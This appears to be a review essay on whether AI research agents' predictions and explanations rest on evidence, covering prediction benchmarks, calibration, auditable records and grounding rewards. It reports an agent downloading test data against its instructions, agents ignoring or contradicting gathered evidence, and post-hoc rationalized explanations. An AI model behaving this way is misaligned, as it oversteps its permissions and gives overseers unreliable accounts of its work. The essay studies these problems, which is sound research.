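It also helps to see the failures, because a reader who knows that the agent made 960 wrong predictions will be suspicious of the 90 right ones. Agents can likewise mislead themselves if they keep whatever scored best. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design machine-learning experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs,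 and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

If an agent could identify beforehand which of its predictions were based on evidence, much of this testing would be unnecessary. Several groups have measured how well models predict the results of experiments, and some of their findings help show whether models' confidence, or the reasons they give, can be used to pick out the predictions that come true.

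### Predicting which research ideas work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had models predict which of two competing ideas did better on most of the tests in an AI paper. The ideas might be two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training, for example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. The fine-tuned model was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

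GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% without the extra training, against a simple baseline of 50%. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing. That is a little unfair, because they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas, and a model guessing at random each time would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time.

The smaller tests are less conclusive. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would get at least that many right about 8% of the time. Each of those 33 pairs compared a new idea with an existing method, and Wen and colleagues don't report what always choosing the existing method would score.

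Wen and colleagues report no confidence ratings, but they did have GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning about the older pairs, and they kept only the reasoning that ended in a correct prediction. After training on it, the model scored 48%, while the version trained on outcomes alone reached 77%. They suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound. That seems likely, because about half of a near-random model's arguments will end in the right answer whatever their quality, so keeping those arguments mostly selects for luck.

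In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models for a number instead of a choice. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working programs for eight old Kaggle competitions (public machine-learning contests). Half the changes were meant to raise the program's score and half to lower it, and 269 gave usable results. Five models then saw each program and the proposed change to its code, and predicted the new score. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the real changes account for. It would be about 0 if the predictions were unrelated to the outcome.

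| Model | Right direction (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 0.13 |

Roughly 43% of the ideas raised the score, so always predicting a fall would have been right at most 57% of the time. All five models did better than that, but some of their success may come from memory, since the competitions are old and public. In one competition, the program has to predict which requests for free pizza succeed. Fable proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. Opus predicted that this would raise the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and it rose by 2.75. Opus may have worked out that only successful requests have a giver, or it may have remembered that this column gives the answer away.

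Bansal and colleagues asked the models for a one-line reason with each prediction but not for a confidence rating, and they did not check whether correct predictions came with better reasons. The models predicted the direction of large changes more accurately than that of small ones, but the size of a change is unknown until the experiment has been run.

An agent that proposes an improvement is in effect predicting that it will work. When asked for improvements, Fable proposed changes that raised the score 88% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it expected to make a program worse at identifying dog breeds. Opus also predicted a fall, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

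Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction on 1,173 experiments from their own benchmark. A model read the plan for an experiment and the plans and scores of earlier experiments in the same run, then predicted the new score. They divided each error by the run's typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. They re-ran some of the experiments and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because identical experiments give varying scores.

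Models have closed about half the gap between the last-score baseline and that limit, or about 43% measured from the better baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn asked the models only for a score, so their results don't show whether they could tell their good predictions from their bad ones.

### Sealed laboratory results

In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access to predict laboratory measurements. One task was to rank the yields of 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed only in one additive. The measured values stayed in a separate grading program. A hundred tasks came from recent papers, whose results the agents were forbidden to look up, and 16 came from unpublished experiments.

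The score is a rank correlation, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The 13 combinations of model and settings scored between 0.227 and 0.478 on the published experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, although its score covers only 44 of the 100 tasks because of safety refusals. In the median run, the agent put 64% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

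On the unpublished experiments, where no agent could have remembered the results, 12 of the 13 combinations still did better than random. Their success depended heavily on which property they had to predict. They all ranked ten battery electrolytes almost perfectly by conductivity, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. When they ranked similar solutions by the range of voltages each solution can withstand, no score was above 0.07 and the lowest was −0.55.

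The agents' confidence did not reveal this kind of difference. In 63 reports on the published experiments, the agent stated the score it expected. The median expected score was 0.61, while the median actual score was 0.49. More seriously, the correlation between expected and actual scores was only 0.13. These reports are a small part of the 1,155 scored runs, and the agents chose to state an expected score, so the result may not hold for agents that are always asked for one.

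One of the best predictions came with low confidence, so a reader who trusted only confident reports would have discarded it. In a task about a strain sensor at four temperatures, ten agents ranked the measurements in order of temperature and scored 0.222 or −0.222. Opus 5.5 scored 0.978. It argued from the material's properties that 900 °C belonged last, but it called the other three temperatures nearly tied and reported low confidence. Luck may have helped it order those three.

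Tu and colleagues also collected something close to a source report by requiring agents to disclose any results they remembered. Such disclosures appeared in 42% of the reports, and those runs did not score detectably better or worse than the others. Nobody could check what the agents remembered, so the disclosures may or may not have been accurate, but they didn't help to identify the successful predictions.

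Asking a second model is a poor substitute for running a second test, because the agents' rankings agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33). One reason is that the agents often ranked results as if they followed a steady trend. Where the experiments differed in a numerical condition such as temperature, a quarter of the agents' rankings followed the order of that condition almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. Tu and colleagues avoided experiments with simple trends when they chose the tasks, so this tendency probably does less harm in ordinary research.

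In hindsight, the agents' reasons sometimes explain why a ranking succeeded. On a task about how efficiently eight boron compounds emit light, the five agents that considered how the compounds lose energy without glowing scored 0.55 to 0.88, while the four that relied mainly on the strength of the light-emitting transition scored −0.50 to 0.17. But Tu and colleagues already knew the scores when they picked out such cases. They also observe that, in their reports, the agents tested small changes to the chosen calculation but not whether it suited the quantity being measured.

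### Whether an explanation improves a forecast

If an agent's explanation contains real information about an experiment, it should help someone to predict the result. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, tested this with 336 planned changes to machine-learning models. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation of what each change would do and why. In separate sessions, the same model forecast the result from one of three prompts:

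- a description of the case and the planned change;
- the description and the explanation written for that case (the matched explanation);
- the description and an explanation written for another case.

*R*<sub>D</sub>, *R*<sub>M</sub> and *R*<sub>S</sub> are the average errors with each prompt, in that order. If *R*<sub>D</sub> − *R*<sub>M</sub> is positive, the matched explanation improves predictions over the description alone. If *R*<sub>S</sub> − *R*<sub>M</sub> is positive, the matched explanation is also more useful than an explanation of something else. Ning and colleagues give an explanation predictive credit only if both differences are positive.

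The cases were 120 small artificial problems, 72 cases from Tox21 (a collection of tests for toxic chemicals) and 144 from OpenML (a public library of datasets). The model made two forecasts with each prompt, which shows how much its forecasts varied.

| | Description only | Matched explanation | Another case's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems, error (percentage points) | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
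| Tox21, error (AUROC) | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| OpenML, error (skill score) | 0.0843 | 0.0917 | 0.0844 |
| Artificial problems, gap between forecasts | 0.86 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| Tox21, gap between forecasts | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.0041 |
| OpenML, gap between forecasts | 0.0100 | 0.0130 | 0.0122 |

The matched explanation brought no confirmed gain in accuracy over the description in any setting. On Tox21, it reduced the gap between the two forecasts by 64.5%, but an explanation from another case reduced it by 59.1%, so most of the reduction came from having any explanation at all. The explanations included predicted numbers, which may have given both forecasts the same starting point. Someone who asked twice and got nearly the same forecast might mistake that agreement for a sign of accuracy.

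Ning and colleagues then gave the Tox21 explanations to a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The gap between forecasts again shrank by about 60% with either explanation, but the average error rose from 0.0182 without an explanation to 0.0202 with the matched one. In a later run with the same prompts, the gap shrank much less, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Two Tox21 cases, identical except for the random seed, show how easily an agent can explain either outcome. In both, the planned change was to describe each molecule by larger fragments. DeepSeek predicted in the first case that this would lower the score, because different fragments would get the same code. In the second, it predicted that the change would raise the score by capturing more of the molecules' ring structure. The score fell both times. Someone who saw only the first case would have found a correct prediction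 with a sensible reason.

Simple baselines did about as well as the model. In the artificial problems, the model predicted "improvement" in 109 of the 111 cases where it stated a direction. It was right 58.6% of the time, and always predicting "improvement" would have been right 57.7% of the time. On OpenML, the average of its two description-only forecasts had an error of 0.0837, while predicting no change at all had an error of 0.0834. The model also gave ranges on OpenML that should have contained 80% of the results but contained 51%. Adding the matched explanation made these ranges 21% wider, but they contained no more of the results.

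These results don't prove that the explanations were uninformative. The model that made the forecasts had also written the explanations, so it could perhaps have thought of the same points from the description alone. On Tox21 and OpenML, the explanation from the other case concerned the same change to the same task with a different random seed, so it may have been nearly as relevant as the matched one. On OpenML, a step that sorted the explanations into standard fields left 78 of the 144 blank. When Ning and colleagues gave Flash the full text instead, accuracy still did not detectably improve.

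Another test shows that a forecaster can use a good explanation. The researchers wrote notes stating the true mathematical form of 40 artificial problems, which strongly suggested whether a planned change would help. Flash's average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points with a true note and rose to 8.2 with a false one. The agent's own explanations were evidently much less useful to the forecaster.

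An agent may accurately report a reason that has no bearing on the result, so predictive credit is different from faithfulness. The test also can't show whether a correct prediction rested on the agent's data. Finding that out would require editing the data, as Zhang and Li did.

### Evidence that agents gather and do not use

Agents also leave written records of their research. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) searched these records for signs that conclusions rested on evidence. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B worked on tasks in eight areas, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra or the metals dissolved in a solution. Sonnet then labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements in a sample of the records and drew links between them.

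| Share of records with at least one case (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered and not used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Claim never tested | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |

Overall, 68% of the records contained evidence that the agent gathered but did not use, and 53% contained an untested claim. Only 7% contained a hypothesis that the agent had checked with several independent tests. In one record, Sonnet obtained a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but kept guessing structures without consulting the list. In another, Sonnet wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" after a measurement contradicted that hypothesis, then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

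The 68% figure is the share of records with at least one unused piece of evidence, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to be counted. That may be why Sonnet, the strongest of the three models, has the highest rate. Agents also left evidence unused more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks that required them to test hypotheses (60%), and a routine procedure can produce many unneeded results.

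The labelling method may have raised the figure too. Ríos-García and colleagues counted evidence as unused if Sonnet drew no link from it to a later step. But Sonnet read the records in short sections and was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels, but they seem to have judged only the links it drew, which would not reveal the ones it missed. An agent may also use evidence without writing that it did.

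Even if the rates are too high, the examples show that an agent's record can list relevant evidence that had no visible effect on its conclusion. The rates cover right and wrong answers together, so they don't show how many correct answers were lucky, but the agents' results over repeated attempts give some indication. In the two areas involving spectra and dissolved metals, the chance that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts, so one success on such a task is weak evidence that the agent can do it again. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

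### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, a reader can accept a result without knowing how its author came to believe it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

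Claude may have remembered some of the steps, reasoned its way to others and guessed the rest. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so a guessed step that passes is as valid as any other. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter either, because an invalid proof has essentially no chance of passing. In the example of 1,050 predictions, the failures mattered because 5% of the uninformed predictions came true anyway. Readers still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions.

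Most experimental claims have no such checker. A measurement can show that an additive worked in the reactions someone tested, and a record of the data and code lets others repeat the calculation. But people need a reason to expect the additive to work in other reactions, and an agent's correct prediction supports the agent's reason only if the prediction would probably have failed had the reason been wrong.

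## Trials of checks and training that tie answers to evidence

Few questions have a checker as strict as Lean's, but for some, a program can determine whether the prompt contained enough information to settle the question, and then fetch whatever was missing. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tried this with the open model Qwen3-32B.

### Supplying the missing fact

Bronder's tasks give the model a small table of five candidates, with one entry missing, and a rule for who qualifies. The model has to name the only candidate who qualifies, or answer that the table doesn't establish one. The instructions state that a missing entry is unknown, not false, and allow one look-up, which would fill in the missing entry.

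In one task, a candidate needs three yeses to qualify. Lucas has all three, while Emma has two and a missing entry. Qwen wrote that both would qualify if Emma's missing entry were a yes. It then left her out because it couldn't confirm the entry, and named Lucas without looking the entry up.

Each prompt can be completed in two ways, and the model sees neither. Qwen's answer, Lucas, is right by luck if Emma's entry is no and wrong if it is yes. Because the model sees the same text in both cases, neither its confidence nor its account of its reasons can depend on whether it was lucky.

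Bronder's rule for catching unsupported answers uses only the visible table. A program tries each possible value for the missing entry and works out the correct answer each time. If the correct answers differ, the table doesn't settle the question, and any candidate the model names is unsupported.

Of 64 cases with a decisive entry missing, Qwen looked up the entry in 41, declined to name anyone in two, and gave an unsupported answer in 21. Ten of the unsupported answers were wrong and 11 were right by luck. When the program supplied the missing entries, Qwen corrected all ten wrong answers and kept all 11 lucky ones. Marking the answers only as right or wrong would have missed the lucky ones, which made up a fifth of the 54 correct answers. The check took 21 look-ups and 21 further replies, about two of each for every error corrected.

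Qwen had received both a new fact and another turn, and either might have prompted the corrections. Bronder separated the two in a larger experiment, where 33 of 512 replies were unsupported answers. He restarted the model from the point after each of these answers with three different look-up results, which differed by a single character whose meaning varied between prompts. Qwen withdrew all 33 answers when the result ruled them out and kept all 33 when the result supported them. It also kept all 33 when the look-up returned no value, so the extra turn alone did not prompt any corrections.

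These answers are an odd case under Zhang and Li's test. They change when the evidence is reversed but not when it is missing, because the model gave them before it saw any. The check turns a lucky answer into a supported one, which the model would have withdrawn if the entry had been different, but it doesn't change how the model first reached the answer.

The empty turn is also only weak evidence that asking the model wouldn't work, because nobody asked Qwen whether the table was enough to determine the answer. Qwen had already identified Emma's entry as possibly relevant, so a direct question might have worked. Running every prompt twice would also have exposed most of the 33 unsupported answers. They came from 31 prompts, and for 29 of those, Qwen gave an unsupported answer on only one of two attempts.

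The rule needs a clearly marked gap and a program that can compute the right answer for every way of filling it. This is possible for a yes-or-no entry in an artificial table, but nobody can list everything a patient might have said in an interview. The rate of unsupported answers also varied widely between experiments on the same model, from 21 in 64 to 33 in 512.

A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the missing entry in all 512 cases, which left Bronder nothing to repair. Gemma may be good at recognising when information is missing, or it may look things up regardless. Bronder did not give it any complete tables, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

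### Rewarding reasons that agree with the evidence

A check after the answer leaves the model as it was. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, instead used reinforcement learning to change what models write in the first place. Their models read the hospital records of heart patients and named five diagnoses, with reasons for each. A separate classifier compared the reasons with each part of the record and computed a grounding score:

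*g* = P(the record implies the reasons) − P(the record contradicts the reasons)

The grounding score for a diagnosis came from the part of the record that most strongly supported or contradicted it. A model could earn one point for the right format, up to one for correct diagnoses, and up to two for grounding. A wrong diagnosis with well-supported reasons could therefore earn more than a right one whose reasons contradicted the record.

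Tamo and colleagues call a correct diagnosis evidence-based if *g* is above 0.5 and a lucky guess if *g* is below −0.5. A model that recognised the disease but explained it badly would therefore count as guessing, which is not what the word usually means. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 new patients. The accuracy score, F1, balances missed diagnoses against false ones. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers.

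| Training | Accuracy (F1) | Evidence-based diagnoses (%) | "Lucky guesses" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 31.8 | 6.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.1 | 41.3 | 12.2 |
| EvidenceRL | 54.5 | 61.6 | 3.4 |

In Tamo and colleagues' figures, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of this model's diagnoses that were correct by about 18 percentage points. Lucky guesses supplied 6 of those points and evidence-based diagnoses 9.5, so the researchers' claim that much of the gain came from lucky guesses is too strong. Lucky guesses still doubled, even though the researchers had kept only examples in which at least two of the top three diagnoses were both correct and well supported.

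The effect of fine-tuning also differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, evidence-based diagnoses rose by 10.5 points and lucky guesses by only 2.3. All three Gemma models became less accurate, and their lucky guesses rose to 21–23%.

EvidenceRL raised the share of evidence-based diagnoses by 5 to 30 points in all five models that Tamo and colleagues trained with it. But the same classifier gave the training rewards and scored these results. With a different classifier, the gains were 1 to 16 points. Tamo and colleagues attribute the difference to the second classifier's lack of medical training. The models may also have learned to write in a way that the first classifier scored highly.

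The grounding reward slightly lowered accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 57.5 when the researchers rewarded only correctness and format, three points more than with the full reward. Training also required eight sampled answers per case, though the trained model takes no more compute to run.

The reward favours well-supported explanations, but a model can produce one by post-rationalization, settling on a diagnosis from a few clues and then quoting the record skilfully to support it. Tamo and colleagues didn't edit any records to check for this. One of their patients had a 90% blockage in a coronary artery. Deleting that finding and related ones from the record, then running the model again, would show whether the diagnosis depended on them.

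The experiment also included a method in which the model rated its confidence in each diagnosis and flagged those that needed more evidence. A program then fetched medical texts, and the model revised its answer. The share of evidence-based diagnoses fell in five of eight models and rose in three. The program fetched general medical knowledge rather than missing facts about the patient, so this is not a clean test of the models' flags.

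### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can reward calibration more easily, since they need only an answer key. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one should leave a model overconfident. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead describes having the model give its reasoning, an answer and a confidence, then rewarding both correctness and calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

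Guo and colleagues used a reward of this kind. It equals one for a correct answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A model that states its true chance of being right, *q*, earns *q*² on average. A model that relies on a 90% base rate therefore earns 0.81, while one that reads a transcript and is right 95% of the time earns 0.90.

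The reward encourages a model to read the evidence when that makes it more accurate, but not when its memory is as accurate as the document. It also doesn't encourage the model to report its sources honestly, because an answer key doesn't record where an answer came from. Confidence in the reasoning doesn't show that an answer rested on evidence either, since a model can be rightly confident in an argument from a base rate.

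### Records that an outsider can audit

An agent's research can run to thousands of lines of code and logs, and an outsider may not be able to find the evidence for a claim. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much the organisation of the record matters. Their research system files every step of a project with its code, data and results. They took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditing agent to find the false ones. They repeated the test with Kosmos, another research system, and with an ordinary coding agent.

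As the auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 for finding false claims in DiscoveryAgent's work, and lower scores for the other two systems. In one altered claim about Kosmos's work, the share of stars with data in a certain colour band had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the true value was in a separate file that the summary in the record pointed to.

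The auditor scored between 0.135 and 0.315 when it had only the reports. It would have scored 0.67 by calling every claim false, so it must have missed most of the false claims. Readers evidently have little chance of noticing a plausible but wrong number in a research report.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and one of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had the full record and an auditing agent, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched. The groups were tiny, and the comparison doesn't show how much the record and the agent each contributed. Some of the unmatched problems may have been real errors that the researchers hadn't planted.

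These tests measure whether a claim agrees with the record, not whether the claim is true or what produced it. But the record can sometimes show where an answer came from. During a project on proteins, an auditing agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored an earlier state and continued with tighter restrictions. The audit could not have found a download if the model had instead memorized the same data during training.

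### Tying each change of belief to evidence

A record is more useful if it shows what an agent believed before it saw the evidence. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) require an agent to state a probability for every hypothesis it proposes. The agent can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving a reason, and it can't overwrite earlier entries. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below.

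They tried this on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and why. In one case the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after its tests. A reader who knows the outcome can see that the agent didn't expect it from the start, which gives some protection against hindsight bias.

However, the agent both certifies the evidence and chooses the new probability, so it could settle on a conclusion and attach evidence afterwards. Every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these severely enough. The agent had built many of them from earlier, tested hypotheses, so some of its confidence was probably justified. Giving the agent a reversed result would show whether its probabilities follow the evidence.

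They also ran an agent that planned and carried out tests without the protocol, three times for each condition. It recorded no changes of belief, but it had not been asked to. The comparison covers how the agents worked, not whether their conclusions were right. Weaker models had trouble with the protocol. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 ran calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

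### Scoring the written reasons

Sometimes an outsider has only a prediction and the reasons given for it. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 human forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o rated each rationale for 60 features, such as use of past frequencies, extreme confidence, and attention only to confirming evidence. A statistical model combined the ratings into one score. The ratings cost about $400, or less than a cent per forecast.

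The correlation between this score and accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for a forecaster's average over a season. The score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts, partly because even a good forecast can fail by chance. In a comparison across seasons, it still predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy did (0.16 against 0.13).

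Forecast accuracy rose steeply across the lowest third of scores and hardly at all above that. A poor rationale is therefore a reason to doubt a forecast, but a good one is only mildly reassuring.

On a subset of forecasts that people had also rated, GPT-4o's score correlated with accuracy at 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. The human raters favoured long rationales, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. GPT-4o's advantage may be partly due to seeing the forecast as well as the rationale, since the human raters did not see the forecast. On a newer set of questions, the human ratings did slightly better for single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16).

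It is unclear whether any of this applies to AI forecasters. A person's rationale often shows when they haven't thought carefully, but a language model can write a careful-sounding argument for almost any answer. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, a model's explanations produced no confirmed improvement in predicting results. Karvetski and colleagues also note that people may write their reasons after making up their minds, so a high score doesn't show that the forecast was based on those reasons.

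### Checking compared with asking

Asking the model whether its answer rested on evidence takes the least computation of these methods, since it adds only a sentence or two to the reply. The method's reliability depends on the situation. The agents in Zhang and Li's experiment were quite accurate in rating how well their answers were supported when reversed data contradicted their prior knowledge, and they often chose an "insufficient data" option when given one. Without such a conflict or option, the models that Zhou and colleagues tested did little better than chance at naming what had influenced their answers.

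Audits take more work. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose measuring that work as the minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, and argue that checking must take far less effort than producing the research. They describe an AI-written paper that claimed an efficiency gain although computing costs had risen, a mistake that took evaluators hours to trace. In Queen and colleagues' small trial, reviewers with the full record and an auditing agent found one planted error per 17 minutes or so of the time allowed, while those with only the paper and code found one error in four hours.

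The only direct test of whether an answer depended on the evidence is to remove the evidence in one run and reverse it in another. This takes at least two more runs per answer, plus time to edit the evidence, but a user can test just a sample of the answers. Suppose a model gives 800 correct answers and reports that all of them rested on the supplied documents. Testing a random 100 takes 200 extra runs instead of 1,600. If 70 pass, the share of all 800 that would pass is probably between 60 and 80%. The user then knows roughly how far to trust such reports from that model on similar questions, but not which of the 700 untested answers it is wrong about.
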